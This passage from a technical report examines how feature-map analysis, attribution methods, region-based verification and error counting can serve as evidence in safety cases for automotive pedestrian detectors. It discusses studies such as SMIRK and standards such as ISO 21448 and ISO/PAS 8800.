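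For a pedestrian detector, this suggests training several autoencoders and ablating only the features, or groups of features, that recur across them. If the autoencoders find different directions in the same plane, the analyst should remove the whole plane. The figures may not apply to a detector, because Paulo and Belrose, like *Aligned Training*, studied language models.

### Labels, layers and sums

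The images that activate a map most strongly can misrepresent what it usually responds to. Suppose a map's activation averages 5 across 100 images with legs and 2 across 1,000 images with fence posts. The strongest examples all show legs, but the fence posts account for 2,000 of the 2,500 units of activation, or 80%. Gorton therefore divided the range from zero to each feature's maximum into ten equal intervals and sampled images from every interval. The same sampling would suit the leg maps, preferably with images from another city and images taken at night.

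Choosing a layer raises a different problem, because a layer may contain only part of a feature. Gorton at first trained autoencoders on separate branches of InceptionV1, which process the same input with filters of different sizes, assuming that each feature would stay within one branch. Later experiments showed that many features were spread across branches. In one layer, even the feature most concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch had only about 80% of its weight there. SqueezeNet similarly joins the maps from 1 × 1 and 3 × 3 filters, so a leg feature could involve both. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of superposition across layers, which analysing any single layer would capture only in part.

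Damage from an ablation in fire5 carries through to every later block, so the ablation can't show that the detector uses legs in fire5 itself. The restoration test suggested for the 2019 study would be more informative if the analyst restored one leg map at a time and compared how much of the lost score returned at different depths.

The ablation experiments showed that redundancy can stop the effects of single removals from adding up to the effect of a joint removal. Superposition can do the same. The two-channel layer could have a fourth feature, "pole", along (0, 1). A pole of strength 2 gives (0, 2), which the bias removes from the leg reading, as it does for a stroller. But a stroller next to a pole gives (2, 2), the same values as legs of strength 2, so the leg reading after the bias is 1. Removing either object lowers the reading by 1, so the single effects add up to 2, but removing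 both also lowers it by only 1. An engineer who tested each object alone would miss this kind of error, but could find it by testing combinations of objects.

### Searching a region around an image

Instead of asking what one map does, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, ask whether any change within set limits can alter a classifier's answer. Their tool, DLV, works on one image at a time:

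1. Choose a layer and define a region around the image's activations there, for example by allowing each selected value to move up or down by 1. A person should put everything in the region into the same class.
2. Move through the region in fixed steps, each of which raises or lowers some of the selected values.
3. For each point, find an input image that produces those activations and run the network on it. If no such image exists, discard the point.
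4. If the class changes, report a misclassification. Otherwise go to the next layer, with a region that covers the previous one and, as far as possible, finer steps.

Ablation can put the network into a state that no image produces. Discarding impossible activations avoids this problem, but any grid of pixel values counts as an image here, even if it doesn't look like a photograph.

The guarantee covers every point in the region, including those between the steps, only if the steps are "minimal", meaning that no class change can go unnoticed between one point and the next. If an exhaustive search with minimal steps finds no misclassification, none exists in that region. Huang and colleagues say that computing minimal steps is impractical, so DLV refines its steps from layer to layer with limited precision.

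The smallest DLV example shows how coarse steps can miss a misclassification. A network classifies points in a plane as above or below a curve. Around the point (3.59, 1.11), DLV checked the eight neighbours at a distance of 1 horizontally, vertically or both, and found no change of class, even though the curve passes through this region. It found a misclassification only when it varied two of the 20 units in the first hidden layer.

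In large networks, the search has to leave out most of the layer. In VGG16, DLV varied at most 20,000 of the second layer's 3,211,264 values. It picks the values furthest from the layer's average, on the theory that they carry the most explicit information. Huang and colleagues found this more effective than choosing by derivatives, but Melander and colleagues found that many active channels contribute little, which is a reason to doubt the approach. DLV also treats features as independent, which shrinks the search. Two features with ten on-off values each have about a million joint combinations, but searching them separately leaves only 2 × 1,024. However, the search can then miss errors that need a particular combination, such as the stroller and the pole.

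How often DLV finds an error depends heavily on how many values it may change. These are its results on 500 handwritten digits, searching the first hidden layer along a single path:

| Maximum number of values changed | Images with a misclassification found |
|---|---|
| 75 | 52.3% |
| 150 | 79% |
| 450 | 98% |

Nearly half of the images therefore pass at 75 and fail at 450. In another experiment, the network kept the same class for one small colour photograph with up to 125 values changed, but classified it as a "truck" with 145 changed. A network is "safe" in this sense only for one image and one chosen region, and the mathematics does not determine which region matters on the road.

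For a detector with score = 0.9 × legs + 0.1 × torso, a leg map at 5, a torso map at 4 and a threshold of 3, three regions give three verdicts:

| Region | Lowest score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both maps may change by 1 | 3.9 | safe |
| Only the torso map may change, down to 0 | 4.5 | safe |
| The leg map may fall to 0.5, torso unchanged | 0.85 | unsafe |

All three are correct, but only the region in the last row includes cases where something covers the person's legs. Burton and colleagues also question how the choice of features and region sizes relates to a detector's overall performance.

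*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes the method's high complexity and lists later versions that ease the search with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples sequences of changes. According to Huang and colleagues, this kind of sampling is guaranteed in theory to converge only with infinitely many samples. A finite run that finds no error is therefore evidence of safety but does not prove it.

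### When attributions do no better than guessing

Attribution methods give each feature a number for its contribution to one output. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that some of the most popular methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, which applies Shapley values to input features. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, and linear if its attributions for a sum of two functions are the sums of its attributions for each. The models must also come from a moderately rich class, with functions that can bend near one input and stay the same elsewhere, which neural networks easily satisfy.

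A simplified case with one feature shows the reason. Let *v* be the visible share of a person's legs, with *v* = 0 as the reference, and compare three detectors on a person whose legs are fully visible:

| | Score at *v* = 0 | Score at *v* = 0.5 | Score at *v* = 1 | Attribution to legs | Effect of covering a tenth of the legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | −0.4 |
| Detector B | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
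| Detector C | 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 | +0.4 |

The scores change linearly between the values shown. A complete method must give the legs an attribution of 4 in every case, because that is the total difference in score from the reference. An analyst who sees only this number can't know whether covering a little of the legs lowers the score, and so answers "yes" with the same probability *p* for detectors A and B. The analyst is right with probability *p* for one detector and 1 − *p* for the other. These always add up to 1, as they would with random guessing.

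With more features, completeness determines only the sum of their attributions. The argument still applies when a score is the sum of a leg term and a torso term. Because integrated gradients is linear, it attributes each term separately, and the leg term can again be any of the three functions above.

The theorem doesn't imply that attributions are always useless. In detector A, dividing the attribution of 4 by ten gives the correct loss of 0.4. But an analyst needs to know that the detector behaves like A before relying on this, and Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments with convolutional image classifiers also gave results close to chance. Their theorem is about input features, but the argument extends to hidden maps if we treat the layers after them as a separate model. The detectors with max(A, B) and min(A, B) illustrate a similar limit, since they had the same Shapley shares but reacted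 differently to the loss of one map.

Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Their slopes of 4, 0 and −4 for detectors A, B and C correctly predict the effect of covering a tenth of the legs. Covering the legs entirely lowers the score by 4 in all three detectors, but the gradient predicts this only for A. It predicts no change for B and a rise of 4 for C.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then querying the model directly. Here that means covering a tenth of the legs and running the detector again. If the task is to find how often this causes a miss, testing a random sample of 400 people gives the rate to within about 5 percentage points, without requiring a theory of features.

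### Replies and later results

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse than Bilodeau and colleagues suggest, because attributions also fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. For example, suppose a score is 1 if both legs and torso are visible and 0 otherwise. Hiding the legs, the torso, or both lowers it by 1. No pair of separate numbers for legs and torso can reproduce all three losses by addition. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes attributing the score to groups of features, so the group "legs and torso" would get 1. This requires finding the right groups first.

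In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give a more general result for tabular data. They compare the set of functions a model could be, given its prediction for one input, with the subset that would also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the subset is less complex, measured by how well its functions can fit random labels. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but become informative when its slope and curvature are limited. SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but become informative when the trees are shallow.

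In the detector above, the leg map has a gradient of 0.9 and the score is 4.9. Covering the legs lowers the map by 4.5, so the gradient predicts a score of 0.85. This prediction could be completely wrong for an unknown function. But if an engineer can guarantee that the second derivative never exceeds 0.1 in size, the error is at most 0.1 × 4.5²/2, or about 1.01. With the torso map unchanged, the score must lie between about −0.16 and 1.86, so the detector certainly misses the person. Networks with rectification have sudden changes of slope, so the engineer would need a limit on those changes instead.

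Günther and colleagues conclude that without such assumptions, explanations of single decisions provide no tangible information about a complex model. That seems too strong for gradients, which do show the effect of very small changes at a given input. They propose attaching a guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input, which brings explanation closer to verification.

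Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), who are independent researchers, prove in their preprint *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features that rise and fall together can be faithful, stable and complete ("complete" seems to mean that it ranks every feature). For example, if two leg maps always have the same activation, one training run may give them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another 0.1 and 0.9, without changing the detector's scores. A ranking that reflects the weights reverses between runs, but one that stays the same is wrong for one of the runs. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging over several models, which would leave these two maps about equal. An engineer assessing one particular detector can accept an unstable ranking, but has to repeat the analysis after retraining.

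### One image, one data set or one region

The results of these methods apply to very different sets of inputs:

| Measure | What the result covers |
|---|---|
| Gradient | very small changes to one image or its activations |
| Attribution or heatmap | one image, relative to the method's reference or rules |
| Mask or ablation, single image | one image and the exact change the analyst made |
| Average effect of an ablation, Neuron Shapley | the images in one data set |
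| Sparse autoencoder feature | the activations it was trained on, in one layer or branch |
| Exhaustive search with minimal steps | every point in a chosen region around one image |

Testing on a data set and verifying a region support different claims about new images. If a detector finds all of 300 randomly chosen people with hidden legs, its miss rate for such people from the same source is below 1% with about 95% confidence. It could still fail in rare cases, and the bound may not hold in another city. A verified region contains no failures, but it covers only images close to a single photograph. Verifying a region around each of the 300 photographs would rule out failures within those regions, but a photograph of the next person the car encounters will almost certainly lie outside all of them.

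## Feature-map evidence in a safety case

*Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), a set of slides from the car-parts supplier Continental, defines a safety case as documented evidence with a convincing argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and environment. That use and environment will include situations nobody has measured, so the argument needs a step from each measurement to a claim about them. Burton and colleagues put this step into a formula and ran their 2019 masking experiment to examine one instance of it.

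### From a measurement to a guarantee

Burton and colleagues specify a detector by a kind of contract. As long as certain assumptions about the operating conditions are true, the detector must provide certain guarantees. The assumptions might allow for people who stand partly behind strollers, and the guarantee might be that the detector finds them and places their boxes accurately. No detector manages this every time, so the contract sets a required probability:

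P(*G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) given *A*(*i*)) > required probability.

Here *i* is an image from the operating environment, *A*(*i*) means that the image meets the assumptions, *M*(*i*) is the detector's output, and *G* means that this output meets the guarantee.

Nobody can test every possible image, so engineers compute a measurement *E* on a sample *S*. The measurement supports the claim if the following statement is true:

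if *A*(*j*) for every *j* in *S*, and *E*(*S*) > target, then P(*G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) given *A*(*i*)) > required probability.

If every image in the sample meets the assumptions and the measurement *E* exceeds its target, then the guarantee holds with the required probability under all permitted conditions. *E* can be the share of tests passed or a less direct measure, such as robustness to adversarial changes.

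Read literally, the published formula requires only that this if-then statement hold for some sample. That is almost always true, because an if-then statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, and the first part is false for any sample on which the detector scores below the target. The authors say they don't intend a mathematically complete model. Their explanation fits a stricter reading, in which passing the target on the chosen sample must reliably indicate that the detector meets the guarantee.

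Suppose the contract requires the detector to find at least 98% of people, and the test sample contains 400 independent, representative people. If the detector must find more than 98% of the sample to pass, it can pass with seven misses. Its true miss rate could then be as high as about 3.3% (at 95% confidence), which is above the 2% the contract allows. If it must find more than 99%, it can miss at most three people, which puts the true miss rate below 2% at the same confidence and so supports the guarantee.

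Nobody has worked out such a target for activations. *E* could be the share of people who still activate a leg map when a mask covers their legs. But no value of *E*, whether 25% or 90%, implies that the detector finds 98% of people.

### Four questions about a piece of evidence

Burton and colleagues derive four questions from the formula:

1. Can the sample reveal faults that would violate the requirements?
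2. Is the measurement relevant, meaning that it demonstrably correlates with the performance the contract requires?
3. Does the sample represent the conditions of use?
4. Can engineers extrapolate the result to all permitted conditions, even when they don't know every cause of failure?

The authors answered these questions for ordinary test sets and for the method of Huang and colleagues, which searches for misclassifications around single images. They did not answer them for feature-map sensitivity, so the answers in the last column below are this report's own.

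| | Test set | Search around single images | Feature-map sensitivity (not in their paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds faults? | Measures overall performance, but can overlook a systematic fault such as undue focus on the lower body | Only faults caused by the kinds of change the analyst has defined | Can suggest a fault, but only in the maps and for the masks the analyst tries |
| Relevant? | Yes, because a failed test is a failure on realistic input, though the conditions of use may differ | Unclear, because it depends on which hidden-layer features and region sizes matter | Not if the analyst measures only activations; yes, for the tested change, if the analyst also records detections |
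| Representative? | Probably has the same biases as the training data and may lack rare cases | Exhaustive within each region, but dependent on the chosen images | Dependent on the images, on how the analyst chose the maps, and on how closely the masks resemble real obstacles |
| Extrapolates? | Within limits set by the size and make-up of the data | No clear method | Not to a failure rate |

The doubt about hidden-layer features applies at least as much to the authors' own experiment, because their masking table doesn't relate activations to detections.

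They present the experiment as "counter-evidence" against relying on test sets, because a test set may not expose faults related to hidden body parts. But to show that a test set misses such a fault, they would have needed a detector that passes the test set but fails on people with hidden legs. They report neither result, so the experiment gives a reason to check the test set but doesn't show that it is inadequate.

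### The missing premise

Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, show how easily a safety argument can lack a necessary step. In their example, a detector draws boxes that don't always cover the whole pedestrian. Engineers measure how much each box in the training data would have to grow to cover the annotated box, and find that 1.9 times the width and 1.2 times the height are always enough. They then enlarge every box by these factors. The argument has two premises:

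- The training data faithfully represents the conditions of use.
- On the training data, the enlarged boxes always cover the annotated boxes.

The intended conclusion is that the enlarged boxes will cover pedestrians in use. When the researchers translated the argument into logic, this conclusion did not follow, even with an extremely strong form of the first premise, because an annotated box might leave out part of the person. They had to add the premise that annotations always cover the people, and the rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. A theorem-proving program then confirmed that the conclusion followed.

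The example also shows a limit of methods that combine confidence in separate pieces of evidence into one number. An engineer could be 100% confident in both original premises and compute 100% confidence in a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat the combined number as at most an upper bound.

The argument from the leg maps has a similar gap. The conclusion that the detector misses people with hidden legs also requires the premise that the remaining maps are not enough for a detection.

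### Finding a weakness and finding none

Suppose the leg maps prompt engineers to test the detector on 100 randomly chosen people with hidden legs, and it misses 20 of them. If the contract allows a miss rate of 2% for such people, the engineers can't defend the claim that the detector meets this limit, because a detector with that miss rate would almost never miss 20 out of 100. The evidence against the claim is the 20 misses, while the feature maps only helped the engineers choose what to test.

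A claim about pedestrians in general might still hold despite the same result. If 30% of the pedestrians a car encounters have hidden legs, missing a fifth of them makes the overall miss rate at least 6%. If only 1% do, missing a fifth of them adds just 0.2 percentage points to the overall miss rate, and the detector could still meet an overall limit of 2%. The contract therefore needs a separate requirement for people with hidden legs if this weakness is to count against the detector.

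Finding no weakness in the feature maps is much less informative than finding one. The analyst may have chosen the wrong maps or masks, or the weakness may involve a pattern spread across many maps. Even a complete analysis of the activations would not show how often the detector fails.

Counting failures does give a limit. Suppose the detector finds the person in all of 383 independent, representative trials, the number of images in the 2019 study. If its true miss probability is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁸³. Setting this equal to 5% gives

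*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/383) ≈ 0.0078.

The miss probability is therefore below about 0.8% with 95% confidence. The Munich images would not quite meet the conditions, because they come from one city and nearby images may show similar streets. But a table of activations gives no such limit even under ideal conditions, because two detectors can have identical activations up to the last layer and very different miss rates.

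A negative result from a feature-map analysis would be more useful if researchers knew how often the method detects a real weakness. Suppose one detector in five relies dangerously on legs, and the method flags 80% of these detectors and 10% of the others. The share of unflagged detectors with the weakness is then 0.2 × 0.2/(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 5%, down from 20% of all detectors. Researchers could estimate the two flagging rates with experiments that plant a reliance on legs. The 5% would be the chance that an unflagged detector has this one weakness, not the share of people it misses.

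### SMIRK: a safety case without feature maps

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. The researchers followed AMLAS, a University of York process for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. It prescribes 34 documents, data sets and other items, from safety requirements to a log of erroneous behaviour. None of the 34 is an analysis of feature maps, and the researchers note that SMIRK's models "do not actively explain their outputs".

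Most of the evidence for the detector comes from counting its errors. One requirement is that it miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 simulated images that were not used in its development. Within 50 metres, it missed the person in about 0.18% of images.

SMIRK also has an anomaly check to stop it from braking for objects that aren't people. A second network tries to reproduce the part of the image around the detected person, and the system rejects the detection if the copy differs too much from the original. The researchers reported results for several groups:

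| Group | Images | Misses, detector alone | Misses with anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| People within 50 m | 92,028 | 165 | 2,927 |
| People at the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |
| Men | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Women | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
| Children | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

The detector alone missed 16% of the people at the edge of the image, and the system with the anomaly check missed 22%. The first two rows have the same number of misses for the detector alone and the same number of false detections (22), so they probably describe the same errors. If so, every person the detector missed within 50 metres was entering or leaving the picture. The researchers found this weakness by sorting the test results, without examining the network.

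The people described as "occluded" are cut off by the edge of the image, not hidden behind an obstacle. SMIRK's operating conditions allow at most one pedestrian and no other traffic or objects. The safety case can leave out people behind parked cars only because these conditions exclude parked cars.

The row for men shows a problem that an analysis of the detector's feature maps could not have found. All the men in this data set are versions of one computer-generated figure, a road worker, and the training data contained no road workers. The detector handled him well, but the anomaly check rejected him in more than 2,500 images, perhaps because he looked too different from the people in the training data. He accounts for 92% of the misses the check added.

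Borg and colleagues concluded that the system met all its requirements. Its miss rate within 50 metres was 3.2% with the anomaly check, below the limit of 7%. The 22% miss rate for people at the edge of the image doesn't violate this limit, which applies to everyone within 50 metres taken together. They instead recorded the lower accuracy for this group in the log of erroneous behaviour.

In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. Even perfect detection doesn't prevent every collision, so a safety case also has to cover speed, distance and brakes.

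### Writing requirements for internal features

*Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, Bonarens and Köster, 2021) proposes designing a detector so that engineers can write safety requirements for its internal features. They took the idea from DO-178C, an aircraft software standard under which engineers break each high-level requirement into low-level ones and link these to the source code. This is difficult for a neural network, because most of its behaviour depends on learned numbers rather than source code.

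Their detector computes 256 feature values at every position of a grid. During training, it also learns four reference lists of 256 values, called prototypes, which should be close to the values at the centres of pedestrians and far from those of the background. For each position and prototype, the detector computes the distance *d* and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log((*d* + 1)/(*d* + 0.0001)).

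With the natural logarithm, a distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a distance of 1 gives about 0.7. The detector rescales the four similarities, adds them using learned weights and converts the result into a confidence score, so an engineer can see how much each prototype contributed to a detection.

Feifel and colleagues wrote six low-level requirements. One is that the features at a grid position must describe a pedestrian's centre, and another is that the confidence score must come from an interpretable calculation. A table links every requirement to the code and learned parameters that implement it.

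The design didn't reduce accuracy compared with a similar detector without prototypes. On the "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, the log-average miss rate was 13.78% with four prototypes and 14.90% for a simplified version of CSP, the detector on which the design is based. The paper's text gives 15.52% instead of 14.90% for what seems to be the same result. The full version of CSP achieved 11.00%.

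The evidence that the detector meets the six requirements is weaker. The researchers plotted feature values from 16 images and compared similarities across the validation data. Detected pedestrians were clearly separate from the background, but the similarities for missed pedestrians overlapped with those for detected ones. The researchers describe this evidence as qualitative and say that a conclusive safety argument needs tests with measurable results. The layers that compute the 256 values also remain uninterpretable.

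A detector could meet all six requirements and still depend too much on legs, because a prototype for a pedestrian's centre may reflect the legs as much as the torso. The researchers suggest learning prototypes for separate body parts in future. Engineers could then require that a person with a visible head and torso stays above the detection threshold without the leg prototype. For example, if the legs contribute 1.5 to the raw score, the torso 1.2 and the head 0.8, the score without the legs is 2.0, and a detector with a threshold of 1.8 still finds the person. But an obstacle over the legs could also change the torso's similarity, so engineers would still have to test the detector on people whose legs are actually hidden.

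Schwalbe describes another way to get measurable results from internal features. An analyst trains a small model to recognise a concept such as "head" from the network's activations, then checks a logical rule on new images, such as that the network must report a person wherever there is a head. If the small model finds 1,000 heads and the network reports no person at 40 of them, the rule fails in 4% of cases. These cases are worth inspecting, but the 4% is not a miss rate, because the small model may have misclassified a street lamp as a head or missed the same people as the network.

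### What standards and guidance require

Three international documents matter most for pedestrian detection in cars. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken chip. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system performs too poorly for the situation. A detector's learned reliance on legs falls under this standard. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements both with guidance on artificial intelligence.

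According to Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, these standards describe the results that a manufacturer must achieve without prescribing methods. Cheng and colleagues likewise note that ISO 21448 leaves the construction of evidence open to interpretation. Feature-map analysis is therefore an option for a manufacturer and not a requirement:

| Document | What it requires or recommends | Place for feature-map analysis |
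|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Find and evaluate conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour | Optional way to find such conditions |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Identify errors, faults and performance limitations of the AI system; treats explainability as a safety-related property | Optional part of the safety analysis |
| AMLAS | 34 items of evidence | No separate item |
| DO-178C (aircraft software) | Links between requirements and source code | Not designed for learned features |

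ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to suggesting the use of feature-map evidence in a safety case. It has an annex on explainability and lists techniques such as counterfactual analysis, the study of what would have happened if something had been different. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 also recommends deriving safety requirements partly from safety analyses of the AI system. A suspected reliance on legs could therefore lead to a new requirement for detecting people whose legs are hidden.

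The final evidence would still have to be about performance. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. Activation percentages are not error rates, so they can't show that a detector meets such a target.

Borg and colleagues list the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) among the bodies working on ways to complement conventional safety standards for machine learning.

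Priyadershi and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA go further than the text of the standards. They derived 19 criteria from AMLAS and the three ISO documents, and scored six types of explanation method by whether their output could in principle meet each one. Grad-CAM failed 14 of the 19, and they consider it admissible only for verifying a trained model. They argue that engineers need a causal chain from a condition in the world to dangerous behaviour in order to identify hazards.

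For hidden legs, the chain could be:

parked car hides legs → leg maps lose activation → score falls below threshold → detector reports no person → car doesn't brake.

The 2019 table covers only the first arrow, with a mask in place of the car.

Their scores depend on how they read the standards. They take "cause" strictly, to mean what would happen if someone intervened, and acknowledge that other readings would favour particular methods less. They also assigned all the scores themselves.

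Their own experiment shows that evidence of the right type can still be wrong or incomplete. They altered images from 1,996 driving clips in seven ways, such as adding fog or changing the brightness, and measured how the path planned by a driving model changed. A simple comparison of clean and altered images found an effect for all seven alterations, but the fitted causal model included only three at the strictest statistical setting and four at looser ones. The researchers conclude that a simpler method can be useful for screening, as long as nobody presents it as the causal evidence the safety case needs.

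### Reasons for and against including it

Feature-map analysis is most useful for deciding what to test. Engineers who apply ISO 21448 try to turn unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones, and unexpected behaviour in a feature map could point to a scenario that nobody has listed. The 2019 study isn't an example of this, because its authors had already thought of hidden body parts.

It can also help explain a failure that tests have confirmed. Suppose the detector misses people behind parked cars. If its head and torso maps are still active, the later layers probably give them too little weight. If no map responds to a head and torso without legs, the problem lies in the earlier layers. Engineers could then decide whether to retrain the last layers or the whole network.

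It is less certain that internal analysis leads to better repairs, because SAFE, which does not use the tested network's internal values, improved accuracy more than HUDD, which does. If the safety case relies on feature-map analysis, engineers have to repeat that analysis after any repair.

The main argument against including such evidence is that it can look more conclusive than it is. An assessor might mistake a drop from 84.63% to 5.0% for a measure of how often the detector fails. An analysis that finds no weakness is riskier still, because a manufacturer could present it as evidence that none exists. SMIRK also shows that simpler methods can find weak groups, including one caused by a component outside the detector.

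These objections are good reasons to keep activations out of the argument that a detector is safe enough, but they don't rule out using activations to plan tests. The safety case could record the suspected weakness, the test it led to and the number of misses.

A test aimed at a suspected weakness is not a representative sample, so engineers must weight its results by how common each group is in normal use. Suppose they test 400 people with hidden legs and 400 others, and the detector misses 40 of the first group and 4 of the second. The miss rate over all 800 is 5.5%. If only 5% of the people a car encounters have hidden legs, the estimate for normal use is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%. The safety case should report this figure together with the 10% for people with hidden legs, because the average alone would hide the weakness.

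The analysts also need to keep the final test images separate, because AMLAS requires verification data that has not influenced training. If they use these images to find suspicious maps and then retrain the detector to correct them, the images have influenced training, and a good result on them no longer shows how the detector will perform on new people. The analysts should therefore use the development data to look for weaknesses and keep the verification data for counting misses at the end.
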